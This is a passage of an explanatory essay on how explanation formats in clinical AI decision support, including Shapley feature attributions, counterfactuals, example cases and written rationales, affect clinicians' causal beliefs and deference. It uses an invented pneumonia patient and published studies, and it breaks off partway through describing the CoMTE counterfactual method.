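# How explanation formats affect clinicians' judgements of causality and authority in AI decision support

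## What do the four kinds of explanation show, and how can a change in perception be measured?

A clinical decision support system is software that gives a clinician a prediction or recommendation about a particular patient. Some systems are simple, such as those that warn that two drugs on a patient's chart interact. Much of the newer software uses machine learning. Developers train a model on the records of past patients, and the model then estimates, for example, how likely a new patient is to have sepsis or to need intensive care by the next day. Such a model can have millions of parameters, and doctors can't work out the reasons for a prediction by reading them. Developers therefore often add an explanation, which is additional output meant to show why the model made that prediction.

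An explanation can change what a clinician believes about the patient and about the software. Perceived causality is what the clinician believes causes the patient's outcome, as distinct from what changes the model's score. Perceived authority is how far the clinician treats a recommendation as a reason to defer, beyond the evidence it offers. Both are hard to observe, and most studies measure something related instead.

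### One patient, four explanations

Take an invented patient. A woman of 52 is on a general ward with pneumonia. Software there estimates each patient's risk of deterioration, which here means a move to intensive care or death within 24 hours, and sends an alert when the estimate passes 20%. The average on the ward is 10%. Hers is 30%. The doctor who opens the alert might see any of these:

| Explanation format | What appears on the screen |
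|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Supplied oxygen +9 points, breathing rate +7, lactate +6, age −2 |
| Counterfactual | "The alert would not have fired with less supplied oxygen and slower breathing." |
| Example-based | "Of the ten most similar past patients, three deteriorated." |
| Natural-language rationale | "Risk is high because the patient's oxygen need is rising." |

A feature attribution gives each input a score for how much it contributed to the prediction. On a scan, the scores appear as a heat map over the image. Software often computes them as Shapley values, a method from game theory. The four scores here add up to 20 points, the gap between the ward's average of 10% and this woman's 30%. Lactate is a substance that can build up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen. Age lowers the estimate because she is younger than most people on the ward. *Design Patterns of Human-AI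 Interfaces in Healthcare* (Sheng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 43 papers on interfaces for health professionals and found that designers commonly put the scores next to the patient's actual measurements. The measurements are useful because a doctor who sees only "+7" can tell that the breathing rate raised the estimate, but not whether the rate is alarming.

A counterfactual explanation states which input changes would have changed the prediction. It omits most of the patient's data. This one omits lactate, which added 6 points, because changing other inputs would have been enough to bring the estimate below 20%. Another counterfactual that includes lactate might be equally true. Short counterfactuals are normal. *Enhancing Framingham Cardiovascular Risk Score Transparency through Logic-Based XAI* (2026) generates them for a long-established heart-risk score, and more than 80% involve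 one or two features.

Example-based explanations show similar or typical past cases in support of the prediction. Sheng and colleagues also include counterfactual cases, meaning past patients for whom the model gave a different answer. Unlike a hypothetical version of this woman who breathed more slowly, past patients have known outcomes. The example uses three in ten to match the predicted 30% for convenience, but the two figures can differ, and the count depends on which patients the software treats as similar.

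A natural-language rationale gives the reasons in sentences, which may come from a template, a person or a language model. The sentence on the ward adds content to the attribution it appears to translate. The model's input is the amount of oxygen staff are supplying, whereas "oxygen need" is a condition of the patient's body, and "rising" is a trend that none of the four scores shows. A language model's rationale can differ more from the attribution. *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026) reports that a language model usually wrote a concise account pointing in the right direction, but its accounts matched the attributions for the same predictions only modestly. A rationale can make medical sense and still lack faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the model's output.

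Real interfaces often mix the formats. *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking* (Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues, 2022) describes an interface shown to healthcare workers that combined three of them on one screen. It coloured the past diagnoses that had counted towards the prediction blue (attribution), added in yellow the missing diagnoses that would have changed it (counterfactual), and put a written summary underneath (rationale). Because the three appeared together, any effect of the interface cannot be assigned to one of them.

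### Three causal questions

The "because" in the rationale could answer any of three questions:

- The model question: what moved the score from 10% to 30%?
- The illness question: what is making this woman ill?
- The treatment question: what would make her better?

For this patient the answers barely overlap. Supplied oxygen, breathing rate and lactate moved the score. Bacteria in her lungs are making her ill. The right antibiotic would probably help, and neither the bacteria nor the antibiotic appears anywhere on the screen. The questions can even pull in opposite directions. A heavy sedative would slow her breathing, and so might lower the score, and it could kill her. (Supplied oxygen sets a similar trap, since a high flow marks a sick patient and also keeps her alive.)

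An explanation of a model shows only how the model reached its output. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, a short piece from a British research hub on causality in healthcare AI, illustrates how easily a reader can mistake this for an explanation of the patient's condition. Software flags a patient for sepsis, and the explanation lists low blood pressure as the leading contributor. The doctor infers that sepsis made the pressure drop. That is plausible and may be true, but the explanation shows only that the low reading raised the score, and a model can use any correlation in its training data to get a score right. In CHAI's starkest example, a model correctly classifies a brain scan as cancerous, and the explanation method traces the classification to the patient's eyeball.

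Explanations may only partly answer even the question about the model. CHAI distinguishes methods that identify features sufficient to cause a classification from popular methods such as SHAP, which computes attributions from Shapley values. According to CHAI, SHAP scores should not be interpreted causally.

*Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (Mattioli and Pelillo, 2026), a review of philosophical work on medical explanation, describes Alex London's argument that medicine often succeeds with well-tested associations and no firm causal model. On this view, accuracy should come before rationales. That seems right for some decisions. Whether a nurse should check a patient every hour or every four hours depends on how likely she is to get worse, so an accurate prediction largely settles it. Choosing a drug depends on what the drug would do, and an association is not enough to establish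 that. Philosophers discussed in the review ask for two kinds of evidence before accepting a causal claim in medicine, evidence that the factor and the outcome are statistically associated and evidence that a mechanism links them. A feature attribution supplies neither, because it only describes the behaviour of a model, which may have learned a causal link or an association that isn't causal.

Mattioli and Pelillo suggest that feature attribution may be enough to communicate a risk, but that justifying an intervention requires a counterfactual or a mechanism. A counterfactual can do this only if it is about the patient, such as "She would be less likely to deteriorate on this antibiotic." "The alert would not have fired at a slower breathing rate" is a claim about the software, even though it mentions a vital sign.

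### Advice that adds a reason and advice that replaces one

Suppose the doctor had put the woman's risk at 10% before she opened the alert. She can treat the 30% as one more piece of evidence. She goes back to the bedside, finds the patient sitting up and talking in full sentences, weighs that against the number and settles on 20%. Or she can replace her own assessment with the 30% and ring intensive care, disregarding what she saw at the bedside. The software influences her in both cases. She treats it as an authority to the extent that she stops weighing its estimate against other evidence.

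The distinction comes from the philosophy of testimony. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) calls the view that a reliable system's output should replace the user's own reasons AI Preemptionism, and defends a rival view that the output is a contributory reason, to be added to the user's others. The argument for replacement is that if a system reliably does better than you, mixing your own judgement back in tends to make the result worse. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) applies this to medicine, concluding that once AI outperforms doctors at key tasks, they would have an obligation to defer to it or bring their judgements into line with it. Lange replies that the user may have evidence the system never had, and that a doctor who gives up her own reasons for an opaque verdict gets no reasons in return.

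In his own account, the user still defers by default, unless the question lies outside the domain in which the system was validated, there are signs of bias or recurring error, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has evidence the system plausibly did not consider. A doctor has such evidence if they know that the woman had just walked back from the bathroom when the nurse counted her breaths.

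Lange writes about what people ought to do, while perceived authority concerns what they actually do. High perceived authority is not in itself a mistake if the system warrants it. Clinicians sometimes describe the line between advice and authority in their own words. One intensive-care doctor in *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (2024) was uncomfortable with software that recommends an action and said "I'd rather be presented the data that's there", leaving the decision to the doctor. A senior doctor in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a 2026 interview study, treated advice as an added reason, saying that a plausible explanation would force a rethink.

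American regulation draws a similar line. In January 2026 the FDA, which regulates drugs and medical devices, issued guidance on which decision support software is not regulated as a device. One condition is that clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation for themselves, so that they do not "rely primarily" on it. Software for urgent decisions fails this condition because the FDA doubts that clinicians will have time for the review. The ward alert would very likely count as a device, since the FDA's examples of software it still oversees include one that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours.

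### What studies measure

Self-reported trust is the easiest measure to collect. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), a study of a risk-prediction tool with clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics, used a questionnaire in which they agreed or disagreed with statements such as "I can trust the system". Another item asked whether the explanations honestly reflect the system's reasoning. Clinicians have no way of checking this, so their answers record their impression of the explanations.

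Clinicians can also rate a model's explanations higher when its predictions are worse. In *TRIAGE* (2026), two clinicians scored written rationales for risk predictions from 1 to 5. Rationales from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model since superseded by newer ones, averaged 4.68, against 4.48 for the paper's own system. But GPT-5.1's predictions were much weaker on one of the paper's patient datasets, where it scored 49.3 against the system's 59.0 on a standard measure of how well a model picks out the patients who go on to have the outcome. Two raters is very few, but the example is enough to show that this mismatch can happen.

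Change of decision measures reliance, which means acting on the advice. Researchers usually record one judgement before the advice and another after it. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023) had 32 physicians estimate the survival chances of 59 critically ill patients from their charts, then showed them the estimate of one of two AI systems, only one of which came with explanations. Where the judgement is a yes or a no, researchers count the switches, but this misses changes of mind that don't alter the decision. If the ward doctor goes from 10% to 20% and would call intensive care only at 25%, the count leaves out a large change in her judgement. A switch also doesn't necessarily show deference. In *Bridging algorithmic prediction and clinical agency*, a small pilot from July 2026 with invented patients,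 physicians choosing antidepressants revised their choice most often when they set for themselves how much each predicted benefit and side effect should count.

Researchers test for overreliance by planting wrong advice and measuring how often people agree with it. *Do as AI say* (2021) did this with diagnostic advice and reports that physicians at all levels of expertise often failed to dismiss the wrong advice, whether it supposedly came from an AI or from a colleague. Researchers also need to measure how often people follow correct advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised that rate from 69.9% to 74.6%, while the rate at which people overrode wrong advice went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference well within chance. Together, these results give no sign that people got better at telling good advice from bad, although the first result alone would suggest that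 explanations help people judge advice.

Weight of advice is a finer measure, for judgements that come as numbers. It is the share of the distance to the advice that a person travels:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

The ward doctor began at 10%, received advice of 30% and ended at 20%. Her weight of advice is (20 − 10) ÷ (30 − 10), or 0.5. She would have scored 0 if she had stayed at 10% and 1 if she had moved to 30%. Psychologists use the measure widely, and *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pools 129 independent samples. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* gives a typical average of about 0.3, which means that people usually favour their own first estimate over the advice.

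The formula handles some cases poorly. If the doctor had started at 30%, it would require dividing by zero, so researchers exclude anyone who agreed with the system from the start. If she had overshot to 35%, she would score 1.25. Bruun, White and colleagues (2022), in *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer*, cut such values back to 1. If she had moved away from the advice, to 5%, she would score −0.25. The version that Panigutti and colleagues use ignores the sign of the change, so it would give her 0.25, as if she had moved a quarter of the way towards the advice.

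A more serious problem is that averages can hide how individual doctors respond to advice. The mean weight of advice is 0.5 when ten doctors each move halfway towards the system's advice, but also when five copy the system and five ignore it. Doctors in the first group may well have considered the advice alongside other reasons, while the five who copied the system may have stopped weighing reasons altogether. A study that reports only the mean leaves out these differences between doctors, which are the most relevant to authority.

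The study by Panigutti and colleagues shows how far the measures can diverge within a single experiment. They analysed responses from 28 healthcare workers, including 20 nurses and 5 doctors, who estimated online the chance that a patient would soon have a heart attack. The advice came from Doctor AI, a recurrent neural network from 2016. Each participant judged one patient with the bare prediction and a comparable patient with the mixed explanation described above. The median weight of advice was 0 without the explanation, so at least half of the participants did not change their estimates, and 0.31 with it, although many of them disliked the explanation. Trust ratings, changes in confidence and stated intention to use the system did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

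Two choices in the experiment's design limit what that result shows. Doctor AI predicted only yes or no, and the researchers entered each yes into the formula as 100%, which is more certain than any sensible nurse would be. They also chose only patients for whom the prediction was correct, so moving towards the advice was always an improvement, and the experiment could not have detected overreliance.

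Calibration is the agreement between how confident someone is and how often they are right. If the doctor puts a hundred patients at 20%, about twenty of them should deteriorate. One patient can never show it, and neither can a confidence slider on its own: an explanation that makes doctors surer has improved their calibration only if they were too unsure before. ("Trust calibration", a phrase common in this literature, means something else, namely trusting a system about as much as its reliability deserves.)

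### Which measures bear on authority, and which on causality

Reliance on wrong advice is the clearest evidence that a doctor treats the system as an authority, since a doctor who follows a bad recommendation despite good evidence at the bedside has probably stopped weighing that evidence. This is still an inference, because she may have weighed everything and reached the wrong conclusion.

A study can use weight of advice to assess authority only if it holds the evidence constant. An explanation adds information, and a doctor who moves further toward the advice because she has learned something is not deferring "beyond the evidence". Bruun and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only the label. They gave 283 palliative-care clinicians identical survival estimates, telling some that the number came from a prognostic algorithm and others that it came from another clinician. The mean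 weight was 0.44 for the algorithm and 0.31 for the other clinician, a gap that differences in the estimates cannot explain.

Eye tracking comes closer than acceptance rates to measuring how people weigh information. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), explanations did not significantly change how often users accepted advice about staff rotas, but they drew users' eyes away from the rota on which the decision depended. Users seemed to read the explanation instead of checking the rota. Acceptance rates alone would have missed this, although staff scheduling is very different from clinical decisions about pneumonia, and where people look does not establish what they judge. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that measures of trust, reliance, acceptance and task performance all miss important ways in which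 clinicians use such systems well and in which the systems fail them.

Trust ratings are weak evidence of how much authority a doctor gives a system, because she can trust it and still check it. Calibration measures how good her judgements are, and is only indirect evidence of authority.

None of these measures directly captures judgements of causality. Our ward doctor's 0.5 is compatible with any belief about what is wrong with the patient. The closest evidence tends to come from users' comments. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), explanations did not significantly increase adherence beyond the bare suggestion, but several users remarked that the features listed as important did not seem physiologically plausible. They apparently expected the features behind the model's suggestion to make sense as causes in the body.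 Medical AI researchers use the word "causability" for how well an explanation supports an expert's causal understanding, but this is a goal, and a high trust score does not show that an explanation has achieved it.

Researchers could easily test for a change in causal belief by asking a doctor what is driving the woman's decline, showing the doctor one of the four explanations, and asking again. They could then ask whether slowing the woman's breathing with a sedative would make her safer. A doctor who has mistaken the counterfactual for medical advice should say yes. No published study appears to have asked clinicians such questions across all four formats, so most claims about how a format affects causal belief have to rely on measures of something else.

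## Do feature attributions tell clinicians what causes a patient's risk?

Feature attribution scores do not tell a doctor what is causing a patient's risk, because of how they are calculated. The calculation also has two versions, which can produce different scores for the same patient from the same model.

### How the scores are calculated

Game theorists use Shapley values to share a team's winnings among its players. In a feature attribution the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the gap between this patient's prediction and the average prediction. For the woman with pneumonia the gap is 20 percentage points. The score for an input i is:

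φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

- n is the number of inputs. The ward example has four.
- S is any set of inputs that excludes i, and |S| is how many inputs it contains. The Σ means adding up over every such set, including the empty one.
- v(S) is the model's average prediction when the inputs in S have this patient's values and the others vary. With no inputs in S it is 10%, and with all four it is 30%.
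- v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is how far that average moves when input i takes the patient's value too.
- The fraction with the exclamation marks is a weight. (4! means 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or 24.) If the inputs join one at a time in random order, it is the chance that exactly those in S join before i.

For her breathing rate, one possible set S contains only supplied oxygen. The four inputs can be added in 24 orders, and in two of them supplied oxygen comes first and breathing rate second, so this set has a weight of 2/24. If the average prediction is 21% with her supplied oxygen value alone and 27% with her breathing rate added, this set contributes 6 × 2/24, or half a percentage point, to the score for breathing rate. The contributions from all eight possible sets add up to the +7 on the doctor's screen.

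The scores for all the inputs always add up to the gap. But the formula doesn't specify how the inputs outside S should vary, and different choices give different scores.

### Two sets of scores for one prediction

In a hypothetical hospital, half of all patients have a fever. Every patient with a fever gets paracetamol, and nobody else does. A model has two inputs, x1 for fever and x2 for paracetamol. Its output equals x1 and doesn't depend on x2. A patient with a fever has a 1 for both inputs, so her prediction is 1. The average prediction is 0.5, which leaves a difference of 0.5 for the feature attributions to divide between the two inputs.

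Interventional Shapley values let the missing input vary as it does across all patients, whatever the other input is. Conditional Shapley values let it vary only as it does among patients who share the value already filled in. The two methods disagree about one row:

| Inputs given the patient's value | Average prediction, interventional | Average prediction, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
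| Fever only | 1 | 1 |
| Paracetamol only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With two inputs there are two orders, and each has a weight of one half. The interventional scores are:

- Fever: ½ × (1 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5
- Paracetamol: ½ × (0.5 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0

The conditional scores are:

- Fever: ½ × (1 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.25
- Paracetamol: ½ × (1 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.25

The fever and the paracetamol are invented, but the numbers come from *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* by Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), who favour the interventional version. If the aim is to explain an algorithm, it seems wrong to give half the credit to an input that the algorithm never uses. SHAP's creators defined its scores conditionally and used the interventional calculation as an approximation because it was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the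 approximation was the correct calculation, and that attempts to improve SHAP by making it more conditional made it worse.

To calculate interventional scores, however, the software has to run the model on a hypothetical patient with a fever and no paracetamol, and this hospital has never had one. A complex model's prediction for a patient unlike any in its training data may be close to arbitrary. The two versions agree only when the inputs are statistically independent (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*), which vital signs and blood tests almost never are.

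The interventional score describes how the software responds to its inputs. Entering a 1 in the fever column raises the output, but entering a 1 in the paracetamol column doesn't change it. The conditional score instead describes what an input reveals about the prediction. Anyone who learns that a patient got paracetamol can infer that she had a fever, and from that infer the prediction.

Neither attribution measures the effect of treating the patient. The name "interventional" is unfortunate because the method changes only the values entered into the model. Janzing and colleagues explicitly separate these values from the patient's true features, and the one causal fact they rely on is that the inputs produce the output. If a nurse cools the patient, her next temperature reading will be lower and the model's output may fall with it, but whatever infection caused the fever will still be there.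 The 0.25 for paracetamol is positive because feverish people receive paracetamol, and it would be the same if the drug cured them, harmed them or did nothing.

### High scores for things that aren't causes

If the model instead outputs x2, the paracetamol column, every patient in the hospital still gets the same prediction, so no test of accuracy on the hospital's records could distinguish the two models. But the interventional scores swap, to 0 for fever and 0.5 for paracetamol. Paracetamol is now a proxy, an input that scores highly because it stands in for something else. Since the patients haven't changed, the scores can't be describing what makes them ill.

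A suppressor is stranger, because it can have no association with the outcome whatever. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a glucose test for diabetes. They suppose that the reading follows a simple rule:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × grams of carbohydrate + 40 if the patient has diabetes + random noise

In Martin and Haufe's example, breakfast has no bearing on who has diabetes. A patient has a glucose reading of 125. If she ate nothing, the expected reading is 85 for a healthy person and 125 for a diabetic one, so she very probably has diabetes. If she ate 100 grams of carbohydrate, the expected readings are 125 and 165, so she very probably doesn't. A good model therefore lowers its estimate when breakfast was large, and carbohydrate gets a negative score. A doctor who read the score as a cause would conclude that a big breakfast protects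 against diabetes. The model is right to use breakfast because it helps interpret the glucose reading, but the chart can't show that reason. Martin and Haufe note that a feature that really did protect the patient could get the same negative score.

In intensive care, feature attributions probably mislead most often when the feature is a treatment that doctors give because the patient is ill. Vasopressors, which raise dangerously low blood pressure, are an example. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit Sepsis*, a 2026 review, found that SHAP was the most frequent explanation method in this field and that vasopressor exposure was among the predictors that studies most often highlighted. Patients who need vasopressors are sicker than those who don't, and more of them die. But *Integrating Feature Selection, Machine Learning, and SHAP Explainability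 to Predict Severe Acute Pancreatitis*, describing another study's SHAP analysis, lists use of these drugs among the "strongest contributors to mortality risk", which, taken literally, would be a reason to stop giving them.

The best-known case, described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015), comes from a 1990s project that used machine learning to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could treat the low-risk ones at home. One system learned from the records that asthma lowered a patient's risk, the opposite of what doctors would expect. Patients with asthma and pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, which was so effective that they died less often than other patients. Caruana and colleagues then trained a newer kind of model, which shows each feature's contribution on a graph, and found the same pattern in it.

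The explanation in that case was correct. The model did lower its risk estimate for patients with asthma, and asthmatic patients in the records did die less often. The danger was that a hospital might respond by sending these patients home, which would have taken away the care that was keeping them alive. People caught the problem because the pattern was absurd to anyone with medical training. If the misleading feature had been one that doctors already associated with lower risk, I doubt anyone would have questioned it.

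### Do clinicians read the scores as causes?

The argument that they do starts with the charts, which look just like charts of real causes. A bar marked "breathing rate +7" has a direction, a size and a unit, and the bars add up to a total, as they would in a chart of how much smoking and high blood pressure each add to someone's risk of a stroke. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) also cites psychological research on people's strong tendency to reason in causal terms and to treat an explanation as an account of why something happened. A doctor who wonders why her patient is at risk could easily read a list of features with sizes attached as a list of causes.

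This is plausible, but it rests mostly on analysis of what the charts resemble and on the psychology of people in general. Direct evidence would have to come from clinicians who looked at a chart and then answered questions about the patient.

Researchers sometimes use causal language when they interpret feature attributions. *Systemic immune dysregulation and local barrier failure as predictors of septic shock*, a study of appendicitis, concludes from a SHAP plot that good nutritional and immune status "exhibited a substantial protective effect". By contrast, *Interpretable machine learning identifies a clinically inferred inflammasome-associated inflammatory injury phenotype*, a study of children with pneumonia, warns that SHAP values are not evidence that a variable drives severe disease. Two papers can't show how common either practice is, and researchers' wording is weak evidence of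 what a doctor would believe.

Software can present a feature's effect on the estimated risk as an effect on the patient's actual risk. The Sepsis ImmunoScore is a test that American clinicians can order when they suspect a serious infection. It uses up to 22 measurements and a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to estimate the risk of sepsis within 24 hours. The regulator's summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, correctly explains that a positive SHAP value means a feature increased the *estimated* probability. The sample screen in the same document omits that qualification. It lists a breathing rate of 63, a sodium level of 150 and several other results under the heading "Parameters Increasing Risk of Sepsis". The sodium level raised the estimate, but the calculation doesn't show that it raised the patient's risk. Under "Parameters Decreasing Risk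 of Sepsis", the screen lists a white blood cell count of 11.5, which many laboratories would call slightly high. This is probably because SHAP compares each patient with the average in the training data, and those patients were all suspected of having an infection.

According to *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores* (Watson, Updike and colleagues, 2026), the model's makers deliberately left treatments out of its inputs to help it work in new settings. Vasopressors therefore can't appear on the chart. Treatment can still affect the scores indirectly, because fluids and vasopressors raise blood pressure and paracetamol lowers temperature, and both measurements are inputs.

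When the FDA (2024) authorised the device, it listed misinterpretation of the results and overreliance as risks to patients. Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, tested interpretation with 15 nurses and 15 other clinicians. Each completed eight assessments based on real cases and saw the interface both with and without SHAP values. They interpreted the values correctly in 235 of 240 assessments (98%). In all 240, they reported that the values improved their understanding of how the algorithm had produced its result, and all 30 preferred the interface with them.

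That is good evidence that clinicians can learn to read the chart, although 240 answers from 30 people are weaker evidence than answers from 240 people. The two main outcomes were whether clinicians could interpret the algorithm's scores and whether they felt they understood how it reached its result, so neither shows what they believe causes sepsis. The abstract does not give the wording of the questions, and it mentions none about the causes of sepsis or the effects of treatment. A nurse could interpret every score correctly and still believe that high sodium was making the patient septic. It would have helped to ask whether correcting the patient's sodium would make her less likely to have sepsis.

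The study also has a commercial connection to Prenosis, the device's maker, which employs at least three of the study's authors. The abstract names no funder. *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction*, the paper by Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues on the device's development, lists the study's first author with the same affiliation. This connection is a reason to want an independent team to repeat the study, though it doesn't make the result wrong. The repeat would preferably use harder questions, since a test on which nearly everyone scores full marks can't reveal much about where people go wrong.

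Interviews better show what clinicians do with the features once they can read them. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a 2026 study of cardiovascular staff, one clinician said they did not know what a SHAP value was. A brief explanation cleared up most of the confusion, and support for the charts was strong. Many participants compared the features with their own experience. One saw that the top feature was NT-proBNP, a substance the heart releases under strain, and said, "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance."

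NT-proBNP is a good predictor but unlikely to be a cause. It is a sign that the heart is under strain, and removing it from the blood would not help the heart. The clinician may well have known this, since "relevant" could mean relevant to the prediction. But the clinician checked whether the feature was one a doctor would expect, and that check can't separate a cause from a marker, because doctors expect both. It would have flagged the asthma pattern but not vasopressors. The prescribers in the 2023 study who complained that some features were not physiologically plausible were making a similar check, which has the same limitation.

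### Building causes into the scores

Heskes and colleagues add the missing information about causes to the calculation by changing v(S). In their causal Shapley values, v(S) is the average prediction if somebody set the features in S to the patient's values in the real world, and the consequences spread to the other features. Working out those consequences requires a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to each of its effects.

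The fever example shows how much depends on the graph. Keep the model whose output is x1, the fever column, and keep the same columns of ones and zeros, but change what the other column records:

| What the other column records | Causal graph | Score for fever | Score for the other column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paracetamol | Fever leads to paracetamol | 0.5 | 0 |
| A rash from the same virus | A virus causes both | 0.5 | 0 |
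| A bacterial infection | The infection causes the fever | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Paracetamol scores 0 because giving it to someone doesn't cause a fever. Infection receives part of the attribution because infecting someone does cause a fever, even though the model never uses the infection column. The data are identical in all three rows, so the software can't work out which row is right from any amount of this kind of data, and someone has to specify which variables cause which.

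The third row also addresses a problem with interventional scores, which can credit an input only with its direct effect on the output. Heskes and colleagues point out that these scores therefore ignore root causes, such as a genetic marker that acts through other features. Causal Shapley values can report the direct and indirect effects separately. One variant always adds causes before their effects, and in the third row it would give the infection the full 0.5 and the fever nothing. Which split is better depends partly on how people assign credit along a chain of events, and Heskes and colleagues cite conflicting psychological theories about this.

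Drawing the causal graph for a real device takes a lot of work. Twenty-two inputs make 231 pairs, and for each pair somebody has to decide which input, if either, affects the other, and whether something else affects both. Experts will disagree about some of them. Heskes and colleagues reduce the work by allowing a partial graph, which sorts the features into groups and puts the groups in causal order. Somebody still has to decide whether the features in each group are linked by a hidden common cause or by their effects on one another. A doctor looking at the bar chart of attributions would still be unable to tell if the graph contained a mistake.

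Even with a perfect causal graph, causal Shapley values explain only the model's prediction. If the model's output depends only on fever, cooling the patient lowers the output, and a causal Shapley value correctly attributes a higher output to fever. It doesn't show whether cooling the patient would make her safer.

Martin and Haufe come closer to what causes a patient's risk by working with the outcome itself. Their cc-Shapley values score each feature as if someone had set the other features by hand. If someone had set the patient's glucose to 125, the size of her breakfast would be no evidence for or against diabetes, so carbohydrate correctly scores zero. But the formula still treats the feature being scored as observed, not set. When no other features are set, it compares patients who received a vasopressor with the average patient, and patients on vasopressors are sicker. The method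 therefore stops carbohydrate from looking protective but still makes the vasopressor look falsely harmful. It also assumes that no unrecorded factor affects two of the variables, and hospital records omit much of what doctors see at the bedside.

Even a causal score with a correct graph would show asthma lowering the risk of death, because asthma in those hospitals led to intensive care, which led to fewer deaths. That result would be correct for patients who received the usual care, but a doctor deciding whether to send an asthmatic patient home needs to know what happens without that care. To find out, researchers need data on the care itself and a study designed to estimate its effect.

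## Do counterfactuals tell clinicians what to change?

A counterfactual explanation looks more like advice than a feature attribution does. A doctor who reads the attribution "breathing rate +7" still has to work out what, if anything, to do about it. The counterfactual "the alert would not have fired with less supplied oxygen and slower breathing" lists two changes. But making those changes might not help the patient, and could kill her.

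### How software finds the smallest change

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed counterfactuals as a way to explain automated decisions to the people they affect. In the paper's example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. This explanation gives the applicant useful information without showing how the model works.

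In its ideal form, a counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the inputs that carries the prediction across a threshold. Wachter and colleagues find it by solving:

min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

- x is the patient's actual set of inputs, and x′ is an altered set.
- f(x′) is the model's prediction for the altered inputs, and y′ is the prediction to aim for, such as 20%.
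- d(x, x′) is the distance between the two sets of inputs.
- λ sets how much it matters to hit the target. The software keeps raising λ until the prediction is close enough to y′.

Someone has to define distance, because a change of 5 in breathing rate isn't comparable with a change of 5 in age. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each input by that input's median absolute deviation, which is roughly how far a typical patient is from the middle value, and adding up the results. The same change therefore counts as smaller in an input that varies more between patients.

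For the woman with pneumonia, take only two inputs and some invented numbers. She is on 50% oxygen (ordinary air is 21%) and breathing 28 times a minute. Every 2% of oxygen adds 1 point to her estimated risk, and so does every breath per minute. The median absolute deviations are 5% for oxygen and 2 breaths for breathing rate. Her estimate has to fall by 10 points, from 30% to 20%, and there are many ways to get there:

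| Change to the inputs | Fall in estimated risk | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen from 50% to 30% | 10 points | 20 ÷ 5 = 4 |
| Breathing from 28 to 18 | 10 points | 10 ÷ 2 = 5 |
| Oxygen to 40% and breathing to 23 | 5 + 5 = 10 points | 2 + 2.5 = 4.5 |

The smallest change is to cut only the patient's oxygen. If the developer had squared each term before adding, the distances would be 16, 25 and 10.25, and the doctor would see the third row instead. Wachter and colleagues also found in real data that squared distances spread the change over many inputs, while unsquared distances concentrate it in a few. They prefer unsquared distances because short explanations are easier to understand. So what a doctor takes as advice depends partly on a technical choice she will probably never hear about. Neither distance accounts for what happens to a patient who gets less oxygen.

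The search can also produce people who couldn't exist. When Wachter and colleagues first ran it on law students' records, which coded race as 0 or 1, it changed some students' race to a fraction or a negative number. They solved this by allowing only 0 and 1. They also warn that race may have affected a decision even if the counterfactual doesn't mention it, as lactate did in the ward example.

In one medical example, a small neural network estimated the risk of diabetes for women of Pima heritage from eight measurements. According to one explanation, a woman would have scored 0.51 if her insulin level two hours into a test had been 154.3. The explanation does not show how she could reach that level or give any reason to think that doing so would protect her from diabetes.

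Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method uses no causal model and treats the inputs as independent of one another, a simplification that Heskes and colleagues also criticise in counterfactual methods. Wachter and colleagues add that counterfactuals from an accurate causal model might one day help medical professionals choose an intervention. The lack of a causal model matters less for loans, because the output of the lender's model decides whether an applicant gets the money. Patients want better health, and lowering a risk score does not by itself provide it.

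### Borrowing another patient's readings

A patient on a ward has a series of breathing rates, not just one, and the same is true of most other measurements. Ates, Aksar and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning on Multivariate Time Series Data*, devised a method for data of this kind, now known as CoMTE. They built it to diagnose faults in supercomputers. Applied to a high-risk patient, it works like this:

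1. The software searches the training data for past patients whom the model correctly classed as low-risk, and picks those most similar to the current patient.
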